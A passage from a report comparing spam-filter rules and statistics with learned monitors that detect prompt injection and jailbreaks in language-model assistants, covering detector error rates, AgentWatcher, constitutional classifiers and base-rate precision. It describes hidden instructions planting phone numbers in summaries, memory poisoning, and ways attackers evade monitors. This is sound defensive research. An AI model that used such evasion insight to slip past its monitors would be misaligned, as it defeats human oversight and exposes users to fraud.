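The cues also misled people who judged the same emails. Each additional cue in a legitimate email lowered the odds of a correct judgement by about a third, while additional cues in a phishing email made it easier to recognise. The same features that trigger a detector's alarm may therefore mislead the person who reviews it.

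Information beyond an email's wording can correct some false alarms. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify 23,100 emails, most of them machine-written variants of real ones. Given only the subject and body, Gemini mistook 398 valid emails for phishing. When it was also given the sender, links and attachment names, that number fell to 215, and it mistook fewer phishing emails for valid ones. The improvement may be smaller on real mail because a language model had filled in many of these details, and the researchers let it use real company domains for valid emails but only deceptive or invented ones for phishing variants.

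How a detector combines urgency with other features matters as much as whether it includes them. If it raises an alarm only when an answer contains both an unfamiliar phone number and urgent wording, it will have fewer false alarms, but an attacker can evade it by dropping the urgent wording. If either feature alone is enough, every deadline reminder will trigger an alarm. It is safer to raise an alarm for any unfamiliar number and use urgency to decide which alarms a person should review first. Urgency can also help explain an alarm. Hamid and colleagues suggest attaching a profile of an email's persuasive language to a more accurate classifier's verdict, but they have not tested whether security analysts would find it useful.

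## Hand-written rules against statistical filters in email

People who build spam filters have had to choose between hand-written warning signs and learned judgement for more than twenty years. Cormack (2008), in *Email Spam Filtering*, traces the progress of filters from simple rules to methods that learn from examples. Cormack also notes that spam has to carry a payload, often a link or a phone number, which can help a filter recognise it. Figueroa's proposal for Gemini's summaries relies on the same idea. In email, though, researchers have tested rules and learned filters on the same messages and counted the errors of each.

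### Graham's two filters

The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing software to look for individual features of spam. Graham (2002) reports in *A Plan for Spam* that searching for the word "click" alone caught 79.7 per cent of the spam in a collection of personal mail, with 1.2 per cent false positives. The last few per cent of spam was very hard to recognise, and stricter filters produced more false positives. Graham then tried a filter that calculated probabilities from many different words. It missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate mail.

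These figures come from one person's mail, about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 others, and the filter was trained on that person's mail. Graham thought such filters should be trained on the user's own mail, but anyone else who installed a copy of this trained filter could expect worse results.

The filter later lost its perfect record on legitimate mail. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) counted five false positives in about 7,740 legitimate emails, or 0.06 per cent, and warned that the sample was too small to trust the figure. That rate was still about a twentieth of the rate for the "click" rule, which had missed a fifth of the spam. In one month, an improved version of the filter missed 4 of about 1,750 spam messages.

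### How the statistical filter works

Graham's first filter needs two collections, one of spam and one of ordinary mail. It then works in five steps:

1. Split every message into words, including those in its header (the technical lines that record its sender and route) and in its formatting code.
2. Count how often each word occurs in each collection.
3. Turn the two counts into a probability for each word. If a word occurs b times in B spam messages and g times in G ordinary messages, its probability is p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G).
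4. When a new message arrives, choose the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combine them: P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)).
5. Flag the message if P is above 0.9.

Suppose a word occurs 200 times in 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in 4,000 ordinary ones. Then b/B is 0.05, 2g/G is 0.005, and p is about 0.91. Graham doubled the count for ordinary mail to reduce false alarms; without the doubling, p would be about 0.95. The program also keeps every p between 0.01 and 0.99, so that no single word can determine the result, and gives new words a probability of 0.4.

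In Graham's mail, a message containing the word "sex" had a 0.97 probability of being spam, and one containing "sexy" had a 0.99 probability. For a message with both words and no other evidence, the product for spam is 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.9603, and the product for ordinary mail is 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003. The combined probability of spam is 0.9603 / (0.9603 + 0.0003), or about 0.9997.

Innocent words lower the combined probability. Graham received a lot of mail about the programming language Lisp, and none of the spam mentioned it, so "Lisp" would have the minimum probability of 0.01. If the message also contains "Lisp", the combined probability falls to 0.97. A second word with a probability of 0.01 lowers it to about 0.25, and the message passes.

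With only a list of red flags, nothing else in a message can cancel a match. Graham's earlier software partly solved this problem with a second list of words, such as "Lisp", that let a message through. The statistical filter found the same words without help, along with others that Graham had not thought of. It also found warning signs that few people would have put on a list, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text, which turned out to be as good an indicator of spam as any pornographic term.

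### The independence assumption

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the words are independent within spam and within ordinary mail, meaning that the presence of one word doesn't make another more or less likely. Graham acknowledged this assumption, which is common in text classification and gives "naive Bayesian" filters their name.

The words "sex" and "sexy" are unlikely to be independent. In the extreme case where every message with "sexy" also contained "sex", the word "sex" would add no information, and the correct spam probability for a message with both would be 0.99. One such message in 100 would be innocent, whereas the formula implies about one in 3,200.

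One of Graham's false positives shows the same problem in practice. The improved filter treated a word in capitals as different from the same word in lower case. It flagged a genuine email from Egypt that was entirely in capitals, because the capitals made it resemble a Nigerian scam. Graham concluded that writing in capitals was one feature, but the filter had counted it again with every word.

Double counting often leaves a message on the correct side of the threshold, so the filter can still work well, but the probability is less reliable. If an assistant told its user that a message was 99.97 per cent likely to be fraudulent, the user could trust that number far too much.

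Graham also assumed that spam and ordinary mail were equally common, because their proportions changed from hour to hour. That was reasonable for an inbox with plenty of both. Manipulated answers are probably much rarer than ordinary ones, so a filter that assumed the two were equally common would overstate the chance that a suspicious answer was manipulated.

### How SpamAssassin combines its tests

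SpamAssassin, a free spam filter first released in 2001, uses hand-written tests, but no ordinary test decides the result alone. Lynam (2009), in *Spam Filter Improvement Through Measurement*, reports that it had about 800 tests in 2004. Each test has a weight, and the program marks a message as spam if the weights of all the tests that match it add up to more than a threshold, normally 5. In Lynam's example, the phrase "free offer" adds 1 point.

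SpamAssassin's 2013 score file assigns 2.577 points to "Dear Friend", 2.211 to "act now" in capitals and 0.573 to an appeal about urgent business. An email that matched only the first two rules would score 4.788 and pass. Matching the third as well would raise its score to 5.361, enough to count as spam.

People write the tests, but a program calculates most of the weights from labelled mail. Stern (2004), in *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool*, describes a version that uses a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network. For each message, let xᵢ be 1 if test i matches and 0 if it does not, and let wᵢ be the weight of that test. The program calculates

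f = bias + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The program then compares y with the correct answer t, which is 1 for spam and 0 for ordinary mail. It changes the weight of every matching test in proportion to y(1 − y)(t − y). The weights go up if it has scored a spam message too low, because t − y is positive, and go down if it has scored an ordinary message too high. The change is smaller when many tests match.

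By default, the program goes through the collection 15 times, in a new random order each time. It gives extra repetitions to ordinary messages that match many tests, since these are the most likely to be mistaken for spam. Finally, it multiplies each weight by −5/bias, so that a message on the boundary between spam and ordinary mail, where f is 0, scores 5.

According to SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, the weights were based on about a million messages that some 15 volunteers had sorted by hand. The developers aimed for roughly one false positive in 2,500 ordinary messages.

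SpamAssassin's rules are therefore partly learned. A person decides what to look for, and the labelled mail determines how much it counts. This partly answers Graham's criticism that filters like SpamAssassin were right in many details but lacked a disciplined way to combine evidence. It also makes the rules harder to understand, because the weight of a test depends on which other tests are in use. The file lists up to four weights for each test, which the program fits separately with word statistics on or off and with network checks, such as lists of known spam senders, on or off. The weight for urgent business falls from 1.750 with both off to 0.573 with both on, while the weight for "act now" in capitals rises from 1.404 to 2.211.

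The file also shows how rules go out of date. Dozens of tests have a weight of 0, which turns them off. Several of these look for deliberate misspellings that had presumably become too rare to be worth checking for.

SpamAssassin includes a statistical filter much like Graham's and treats its result as another set of tests. It divides the filter's probabilities into bands, each with its own weight. With network checks on, the band for the most innocent-looking messages subtracts 1.9 points and the band for the most suspicious adds 3.5. The developers keep these weights fixed when they refit the others. A message therefore cannot reach the threshold on statistical evidence alone. But if the wording of the invented email above put it in the most innocent band, its score would fall from 5.361 to 3.461 and it would pass.

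### A test on eight months of mail

SpamAssassin's design allowed its rules and word statistics to be tested separately. In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam compared eleven variants of six filters on 49,086 messages, of which 40,048 were spam. One person, whom they call X, had received the messages between August 2003 and March 2004. They gave each filter the messages one at a time, in the order X had received them. After each verdict, they gave the correct answer to the filters that could learn from it, except in the variants meant to work without corrections.

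The table shows ten of the variants. The eleventh was the SpamAssassin set-up that X had really used, including X's own corrections.

| Filter | Ordinary mail flagged | Spam missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpamAssassin, rules only | 0.19% | 9.49% |
| SpamAssassin, word statistics only | 0.17% | 2.10% |
| SpamAssassin, both, with corrections | 0.07% | 1.51% |
| SpamAssassin, both, default settings without corrections | 0.07% | 7.49% |
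| SpamAssassin, both, trained on its own verdicts | 0.11% | 8.11% |
| Bogofilter | 0.08% | 6.63% |
| SpamBayes | 0.17% | 5.86% |
| SpamProbe | 0.34% | 1.03% |
| DSPAM | 1.28% | 1.98% |
| CRM114 | 3.26% | 0.99% |

The rules and the word statistics raised almost the same number of false alarms, 17 and 15 in 9,038 ordinary messages, but the rules missed more than four times as much spam. Together they did better than either alone, with six false alarms.

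This result does not depend on where the researchers set the threshold. Given one spam message and one ordinary message picked at random, the rules would give the spam the lower score 0.80 per cent of the time, compared with 0.15 per cent for the word statistics and 0.06 per cent for the combination.

The two filters also raised false alarms on different kinds of email. Nine of the 17 false alarms from the rules were personal emails to X, compared with one of the 15 from the word statistics. Most of the 15 were receipts and other automatic replies to online transactions. A filter that learns from X's mail can pick up the names and subjects that X's friends use, whereas general rules treat a friend's email like anyone else's.

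Learning alone did not guarantee a good filter. Bogofilter, SpamBayes, SpamProbe and the statistical part of SpamAssassin all grew out of Graham's idea, and Cormack and Lynam attribute most of the differences between the four to their thresholds. DSPAM and CRM114 did worse at every threshold. CRM114 missed the least spam of any filter, but flagged 295 ordinary messages as spam, 135 of them personal.

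SpamAssassin's default settings are for mail servers where nobody reports mistakes, so the statistical part has to learn from examples that the rules provide. Adding word statistics in this way reduced missed spam only from 9.49 to 7.49 per cent. When the filter was given the correct answer after every message, the same combination missed 1.51 per cent. An operator training a monitor for an assistant's answers may be closer to the case without corrections, because a user who believes a false warning won't report it as a mistake.

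Over the eight months, the share of spam that the rules missed rose from an estimated 7.7 to 11.4 per cent, while the share that the word statistics missed fell from 2.5 to 1.7 per cent. Cormack and Lynam take the rise as a sign that spammers were adapting. Nobody updated the rules during the test, though SpamAssassin's developers would have updated them in ordinary use.

In *Combining Bayesian and Rule Score Learning*, Seewald found a much larger gap with the same version of SpamAssassin. On 1,011 spam messages from Seewald's own mailbox, the rules with their default weights missed 64.7 per cent. Adding a statistical part that had been learning from the same mailbox for six months lowered this to 9.5 per cent. Seewald then refitted the weights and trained the statistical part only on messages that the whole system had got wrong. This cut missed spam to between 1.5 and 4.9 per cent, depending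 on which of three colleagues' ordinary mail was used in training. The refitted systems flagged between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent of the colleagues' mail as spam.

The same version of the rules missed 9.5 per cent of spam in one test and 64.7 per cent in the other, so neither figure is a reliable error rate for hand-written rules in general. The spam came from different mailboxes, and the settings may have differed too. But in both tests the rules alone missed several times as much spam as the rules combined with well-trained word statistics.

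### The dispute over the test

Jonathan Zdziarski, the developer of DSPAM, called the results in an early version of Cormack and Lynam's paper "less than credible" in *Review of Gordon Cormack's Study of Spam Detection* (2004). Zdziarski had a reason to find fault because DSPAM had done badly, but several of the objections were serious.

Some of Zdziarski's objections were about how the researchers had treated the statistical filters. They had used an old version of DSPAM and, he suspected, had not retrained it properly after its mistakes. They also started each statistical filter with no training and counted its errors from the first message, whereas SpamAssassin's rules already contained years of human knowledge about spam. Zdziarski argued that SpamAssassin's developers had kept updating the rules while X's mail was arriving, so the rules might have covered some of the spam in the test.

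These objections cast doubt on the low ranking of DSPAM and CRM114, but not on the poor result for the rules, which missed far more spam than the word statistics despite a head start. The objections also suggest another reason the rules got worse over the eight months. If the rules were written with the earlier spam in view, the later spam would have been harder to catch even if spammers had made no special effort to evade SpamAssassin.

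Zdziarski also distrusted the labels. X had sorted the mail with SpamAssassin, and the original labels were its classifications with X's corrections. If X had overlooked one of SpamAssassin's mistakes, a filter that classified that message correctly would have been marked wrong. Zdziarski cited an experiment in which a person sorting email by hand was only 99.84 per cent accurate. An error rate of 0.16 per cent in the labels would be more than twice the false-positive rate of the best filters.

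The version that Cormack and Lynam published in 2007 answers this well. Whenever any filter disagreed with a label, X judged the message again, and the researchers repeated the tests with the corrected labels until nothing changed. A wrong label could survive only if every filter agreed with it. Cormack and Lynam also explain that they chose the version of each filter that was current in February 2004, and that they gave DSPAM the specially marked copies of messages it needed for retraining.

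Cormack and Lynam had a weaker answer to the complaint that X was untypical. X had kept the same address for 20 years and received about 200 messages a day, more than 80 per cent of them spam. Zdziarski put the usual share at perhaps 60 per cent. Cormack and Lynam accept that their results apply more widely only if other people's mail is similar. The combined SpamAssassin also raised only six false alarms in the sample, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.14 per cent.

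Zdziarski's last major objection was that nobody else could check the test. Cormack and Lynam released their testing software, and about twenty groups entered filters in trials that used it on eight collections of mail in 2005 and 2006. Lynam lists the methods behind the new best performers in these trials and in a third in 2007, and all of them learned from examples.

Lynam quotes Zdziarski's claim that DSPAM had reached 99.991 per cent accuracy, and the CRM114 developer's claim of more than 99.984 per cent. On X's mail, with the older versions and the disputed set-up, DSPAM was 98.15 per cent accurate and CRM114 was 98.59 per cent accurate. Zdziarski's objections may explain much of the difference, but independent tests were still needed, because a developer's best result on familiar mail is a poor guide to how a filter will do elsewhere.

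### Rules and statistics in current filters

SpamAssassin still uses both methods. According to the manual for version 4.0.2, released in August 2025, the weights still depend on whether the word statistics and network checks are on. A new test normally gets 1 point if nobody has set a weight for it, so an administrator can write a rule for a new kind of spam and use it before anyone has collected enough examples to fit its weight. Gavish gave much the same reason for using fixed rules to protect Gemini.

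## What learned monitors of language models compute

Graham's spam filter learned which words were suspicious by counting them in labelled mail. Today's monitors for language models also score text, but they differ from one another in what they examine. Four designs are common: a classifier on word counts, a small language model trained for the task, a large language model prompted to act as a judge, and a classifier on the internal activity of the model it protects.

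### Word counts

Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, built a word-count classifier to block attacks in users' prompts. The program first puts the prompt in lower case, removes punctuation and very common words, drops anything that isn't made of letters, and reduces each word to its dictionary form. It then gives each remaining term a weight known as TF-IDF. In its simplest form, this is

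weight = count in this text × ln(N / n)

where N is the number of training texts and n is the number that contain the term. With 30,000 training texts, a word that occurs twice in a prompt gets a weight of about 9.2 if 300 of those texts contain it, but only 1.4 if half of them do. The classifier multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. The total determines whether it blocks the prompt.

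Training fits all the coefficients together, as it does the weights in SpamAssassin. Two words that always occur together can therefore each get part of the weight, whereas Graham's filter would count the same evidence twice.

Rao and colleagues collected 30,937 prompts and held back more than 2,000 for testing. Their classifier, which needs very little computing power, blocked 96.5 per cent of the attacks in the test and 13 per cent of the harmless prompts. (They treated "harmless" as the positive class, so their published specificity is the detection rate.) The full collection contained nine times as many jailbreaks as prompt injections, so the detection rate probably describes mostly jailbreaks. Cleaning would remove a phone number, leaving the classifier with only the words around it.

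### Small fine-tuned language models

A learned monitor outputs the probability that a text is an attack. To make one, engineers take a small language model already trained on general text, such as DeBERTa, and train it further on texts labelled as attacks or harmless. The model represents each word by a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, so it can distinguish "call the bank, not this number" from "call this number, not the bank". A count of single words gives both the same score because they contain the same words.

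These monitors are fast. Sentinel, which has 395 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes about 0.02 seconds to check a text. A rival DeBERTa detector from the company ProtectAI is smaller, with about 185 million parameters, according to *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025).

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested several such detectors on 105,000 texts from 18 public datasets. Of these texts, 47 per cent were malicious. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 detected 37.3 per cent of the indirect prompt injections and flagged 0.4 per cent of the ordinary texts. ProtectAI's detector caught 8 per cent of the indirect injections and flagged 4.2 per cent of the ordinary texts. Deepset's detector caught 99.8 per cent of attacks but also flagged 82.4 per cent of ordinary texts, which makes it useless as a filter. The ProtectAI and Deepset detectors have the same underlying DeBERTa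 model, so the difference between them must come from their training or their thresholds.

### Prompted judges

A large language model can act as a monitor without any special training. The operator writes an instruction that describes an attack, adds the text to be checked and asks for a verdict. Wu and Maslowski gave the same instruction to three models small enough to run on a local computer. They tested the models on 5,000 attack messages from a competition to manipulate an email assistant and on 330 harmless prompts that contained words typical of attacks.

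| Judge | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 9.4% |
| Phi-4 mini | 17.4% | 0.9% |

The harmless prompts came from a dataset designed to provoke false alarms, so the false-positive rates would probably be lower on everyday text. Larger models might also do better. Even so, the same instruction produced either an aggressive monitor or a very lenient one, depending on the model. Wu and Maslowski had tuned the instruction on Gemma, which may have put the other two models at a disadvantage.

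In a courtroom arrangement, one model argued that the text was harmless, another argued that it was an attack, and a third decided. With Gemma, this reduced the false alarm rate from 41.5 to 26.4 per cent, but the detection rate also fell, from 95.7 to 73.8 per cent.

The wording of the instruction also affects accuracy. When Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four versions, its detection rate for indirect injections ranged from 11 to 93 per cent, and its false-positive rate from 1.4 to 18.9 per cent. In the version with the highest detection rate, the model was instructed to act as a security analyst, and it flagged 91 per cent of the harmless emails in one dataset. Such a judge answers only yes or no, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms has to rewrite the instruction instead of adjusting a threshold. Each verdict can also take several seconds on a local computer.

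### Internal activations

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates the probability of an attack from these numbers. It uses the same formula as SpamAssassin's perceptron, with activations in place of test results.

The probe takes almost no extra computation to run because the model already computes the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one), while a separate monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations. But the operator must have access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a monitor that doesn't need this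 access because it reads only the log of an agent's behaviour.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, report that Anthropic runs probes for prompt injection in many of its products. To find out what such probes learn, they trained probes on six open models to detect when a model had just read injected text. The models acted as agents in a simulated bank, office, chat program and travel agency.

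Probes trained in the standard way flagged a median of 98 per cent of the attacks written as plain text. They also flagged 80 per cent of "clean twins", the same moments in the same tasks without the attack. The harmless examples in their training data came from other points in the conversation, so the probes had partly learned to recognise when attacks usually arrived. With no access to the model, a classifier that used only seven statistics, such as the number of messages so far and the length of the latest text, did almost as well on the standard test.

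Kale and Vishwanath then added clean twins to the training data, along with harmless notices in the same format as the attacks. The new probes flagged 96 per cent of the plain-text attacks and 17 per cent of the clean twins. They still flagged 33 per cent of harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, compared with 90 per cent for the standard probes. In applications missing from the training data, the new probes flagged 6 per cent of the clean twins but only 58 per cent of the plain-text attacks.

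The same additions cut the share of harmless notices that a word-count classifier flagged from 81 per cent to 4 per cent. The problem therefore lay in the training examples, not in the use of activations.

Fomin found a related problem with public datasets, many of which contain only attacks or only harmless texts. A probe can do well on them by recognising which dataset a text came from. Given a random pair of one malicious and one harmless text, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored the malicious one higher 99.6 per cent of the time when it had trained on other texts from the same datasets, but 91.2 per cent when Fomin left the whole dataset out of training. The office emails of the company Enron are ordinary work messages, much like those an assistant would summarise. A probe that had trained on some of them flagged less than 1 per cent, while one that had trained on none flagged 17 per cent.

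The probe still did better than the prompted judge on unfamiliar datasets. When both had a false-positive rate of 3.5 per cent, the probe detected 68 per cent of indirect injections and the best usable version of the judge detected 46 per cent.

### What the label requires

All these rates depend on what the researchers labelled as an attack. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier detectors for treating any instruction in outside material as malicious. A writing assistant may receive an instruction from a grammar tool to use the active voice, which is the kind of help the user wanted. Jia and colleagues therefore sort incoming texts by whether they contain an instruction that conflicts with the intended task, an instruction that supports it, or no relevant instruction.

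The right label depends on the user's request as well as the text. "Translate this into French" supports the task if the user asked for a translation and conflicts with it if the user asked for a summary in English. AlignSentinel therefore measures how strongly the model connects the words of the incoming text with the words of the user's request. In the researchers' tests, a classifier with all three categories recognised conflicting instructions better than one with only two.

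An output is manipulated only if the planted content both contains a conflicting instruction and changes the answer. Kale and Vishwanath's labels record only whether the agent has read injected text. In their runs with the main type of attack, the agents carried out the attacker's task only 9 to 30 per cent of the time. A perfect monitor of incoming text would have flagged all of these runs, including the majority in which the attack failed. Failed attempts are not manipulated outputs, though an operator may still want to know about them, and *DriftNet* gives them a separate label.

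In the CoSnitch attack, a false entry in Copilot's memory later produced a false answer about a software vulnerability. A monitor that checked only the latest email or web page would have found nothing wrong.

Rao and colleagues, Fomin, Wu and Maslowski, and Kale and Vishwanath all ran their tests on incoming text, so their detection rates cannot be used to estimate how many manipulated answers a monitor would catch.

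### A summary that ends with a phone number

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email about a parcel. The summary ends by saying that the parcel is at the depot and giving a number to call to arrange delivery. In this invented example, the number could have come from three places:

- The courier wrote its real number in plain view.
- A hidden instruction in the email told the assistant to add the number.
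- A fraudster posing as the courier wrote a fake number in plain view.

A monitor that reads only the summary has no good way to tell a planted phone number from a genuine one. Without a list of known numbers, it can't tell from the digits who will answer the phone. If 1,000 summaries end with the same sentence, differing only in the phone number, and 20 of the numbers are planted, the monitor can flag all 1,000 and be right 2 per cent of the time, or flag none and miss all 20. More training won't help, because the text doesn't contain the evidence the monitor needs.

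A monitor that reads only the model's answer is still useful when attackers write differently from honest senders. For example, a warning about a hacked account would look odd at the end of a summary about a parcel. But if the attacker copies the courier's usual wording, that clue disappears.

The user's request adds some evidence, because a phone number is less surprising in the answer if the user asked how to arrange delivery than if they asked only when the parcel would arrive. The email itself adds much more. A monitor that can tell visible text from hidden text could, like the provenance rule described earlier, recognise the number that came from the hidden instruction. But it would need a list of verified contacts to catch the fraudster's number.

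A learned monitor with access to the email could also check claims that have no fixed form, such as a statement that the user's account is locked when the email never mentions an account. However, it would also read any instructions the attacker has hidden in the email, and these could be aimed at the monitor as well as the assistant.

### AgentWatcher

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, describe a monitor that reads the user's task, the outside material and the assistant's response together. The response can be an answer or an action, such as a payment. Long material makes attacks harder to detect, so AgentWatcher first narrows it down:

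1. A language model processes the task, the material and the response, and the program records its attention weights. These measure how strongly each token of the response draws on each token of the material.
2. For each token i of the material, the program averages these weights over the whole response and all parts of the model to get a single number, aᵢ.
3. It slides a window of ten tokens along the material and calculates S(i) = (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁ + … + aᵢ₊₉) / 10 at each position.
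4. It takes the window with the highest score and adds the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it, so that it is less likely to cut an injected instruction in half.
5. It repeats the selection until it has three passages that do not overlap, about 630 tokens in total.

A second language model, with 4 billion parameters, then judges the three passages. Its prompt contains a short description of the user's task, the assistant's response and a list of written rules. It writes a brief explanation, then answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, it also copies out the instruction it found.

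Ten rules describe what counts as an injection. One covers text that sends the user to an external source, and another covers text that poses as a system message. The researchers added exceptions for agents that use tools. Under one exception, which they used in a single benchmark, the mere presence of someone's phone number or email address does not count as an injection. A presence rule, by contrast, treats every phone number as suspicious.

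Another exception shows how hard such rules are to write. It tells the monitor to trust content from a source the user named, so if the user asks the assistant to read an email from Alice, instructions in Alice's email don't count as an injection. In the Gemini case, the hidden instruction was in the email the user had asked Gemini to summarise, so the exception, read literally, would let it through. The prompt for ordinary summaries doesn't include this exception, but an email assistant with tools could well use the version that includes it.

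The researchers trained the judge on 20,000 examples, half of which contained an injected instruction. On harmless examples, the judge received a reward for answering no. On attacks, the reward depended on how closely the text it copied out matched the real injection, so a correct yes received little or no reward if the judge copied the wrong text.

Wang and colleagues report how often attacks succeeded and how often the assistant completed its task when there was no attack. They do not report detection or false-positive rates. The table shows results from AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, and from two collections of documents to summarise.

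| Test | Attacks that succeed without a monitor | With Prompt Guard | With AgentWatcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent tasks | 22% | 13% | 1% |
| Government reports | 86% | 86% | 6% |
| News articles | 81% | 66% | 5% |

The results for summaries come closer to measuring protection against manipulated outputs than the tests of incoming text do. The planted instructions were meant to put one of four things into the answer: a link to a fraudulent website, an advertisement, a false claim that the user had lost access, or a false report of a system failure. Prompt Guard had no effect on these attacks in the government reports, perhaps because the reports were long.

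AgentWatcher had little effect on ordinary work. The assistant completed 71 per cent of the agent tasks with it and 73 per cent without it, and the assistant's summaries scored the same either way. This suggests that false alarms were rare, but it doesn't establish their rate, because a false alarm doesn't change the score on a task the assistant would have failed anyway.

Direct attacks succeeded just as rarely in both kinds of summary when the judge read the full documents, without the narrowing step. Narrowing did help with computer code, where it cut the success rate of attacks from 10 to 3 per cent. Even with the shorter passages, a check took 8.2 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, so Wang and colleagues recommend using it only for risky actions.

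In one false alarm, the judge called a harmless email an injection, according to the benchmark's labels. A user had asked an agent to buy a set of pencils, and the material included an email from someone called Alice, who wanted a light bulb and offered the use of her account to pay for it. Wang and colleagues admit that the email had several features of a real attack, and that nobody could be sure without knowing whether to trust the sender.

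AgentWatcher is a learned monitor that follows written guidance, although it is described as "rule-based" in the paper's title. A trained model judges whether a text "takes control away from the original target task". AgentWatcher's rules therefore differ from red-flag rules, which a program can check with the same result every time, for example by looking for a phone number in the text.

The exact guidance may not matter much, since the monitor did about as well with ten rules written by another language model as with the original ones. Much of the monitor's skill may come from what the judge had already learned about attacks, though only a test without any rules would show how much. The written rules are still useful because an operator can add an exception without collecting new examples, and the explanation can cite the rule behind an alarm.

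SpamAssassin also combines rules with learning, but people can predict with more certainty which of its tests an email will match than how AgentWatcher's judge will apply a rule.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has used written rules to produce training data for its constitutional classifiers, the best-documented monitors of answers in commercial use. These classifiers are meant to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so they target harmful requests rather than planted instructions.

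Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The "constitution" is a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry but not helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model writes questions in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples and add known jailbreak techniques. The engineers then train one classifier on questions and another on answers, adding more harmless texts to reduce false alarms. The finished classifiers do not use the constitution itself, so a change to the rules takes effect only after retraining.

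After every token, the answer classifier produces a new score that predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer at once. Copilot's guard in the SearchLeak case lacked this ability and acted only after the browser had displayed the answer. Even with a score after every token, the stop can come late. In an early trial of Anthropic's system, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had raised an alarm.

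In automated tests, a model with the classifiers refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without them. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7 per cent more computation.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a successor that reads the question and the answer together. Testers of the earlier system had found that a model could disguise a harmful answer with innocent words whose meaning was clear only from the question. That system checked the question and the answer with separate classifiers, so neither classifier had both. Testers found serious ways around the combined "exchange classifier" about half as often per attempt, although they found only two in total.

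This is direct evidence that context helps a monitor of answers, but the exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the earlier pair. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by first screening every exchange with a monitor that needs less compute, and sending only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The table compares four systems, with the earlier pair's compute set at 100.

| System | Relative computing cost | Real queries refused |
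| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the last system, the probe sends about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the classifier. The final score is then 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe and the classifier make mistakes that are less alike than those of two ordinary classifiers, which helps explain why they work well together.

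Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05 per cent refusal rate with the 0.38 per cent that Sharma and colleagues reported. Their own version of the older design already refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of the improvement didn't come from the new design. Some of the refusals are of genuine attacks, and attacks are presumably a tiny share of all queries, so 0.05 per cent is roughly an upper limit on the false-positive rate.

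These rates might not carry over to manipulated outputs. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful wherever they came from, whereas a summary that gives a fraudster's phone number can be worded the same as one that gives a courier's. Engineers could write a constitution for planted content and generate pairs of emails, one with the courier's number in plain view and the other with a fraudster's number in a hidden instruction. But if the summaries of the two emails differed only in the number, a classifier trained only on summaries would get nearly identical texts with opposite labels, and it would need the emails to learn the difference.

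## False alarms and the rarity of attacks

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it seldom flags an ordinary answer, because ordinary answers may outnumber manipulated ones by thousands to one. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, depends on the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f.

### From error rates to precision

Of N answers, bN are manipulated, and the detector flags dbN of those. The remaining (1 − b)N are ordinary, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms removes N:

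precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose an assistant gives a million answers, 100 of them manipulated. A red-flag rule detects 80 per cent of the manipulated answers and flags 1.2 per cent of ordinary ones, roughly the rates at which Graham found the word "click" in spam and in legitimate email. A learned monitor detects 90 per cent and flags 0.1 per cent. These figures are illustrative. Graham's come from one person's mail in 2002, and the monitor's rates and the base rate are invented.

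The rule catches 80 manipulated answers and raises about 12,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 150 is correct. The monitor catches 90 and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so about one in 12 is correct.

A detector that catches 80 of the 100 manipulated answers can raise no more than 80 false alarms among the 999,900 ordinary answers if at least half its alarms are to be correct. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.008 per cent, or 1/150 of the rule's. Catching more attacks would help much less. If the rule caught all 100 manipulated answers but kept its false-positive rate, about one alarm in 120 would be correct.

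The next table keeps both detectors the same and changes only the base rate.

| Share of answers manipulated | Rule's precision | Monitor's precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
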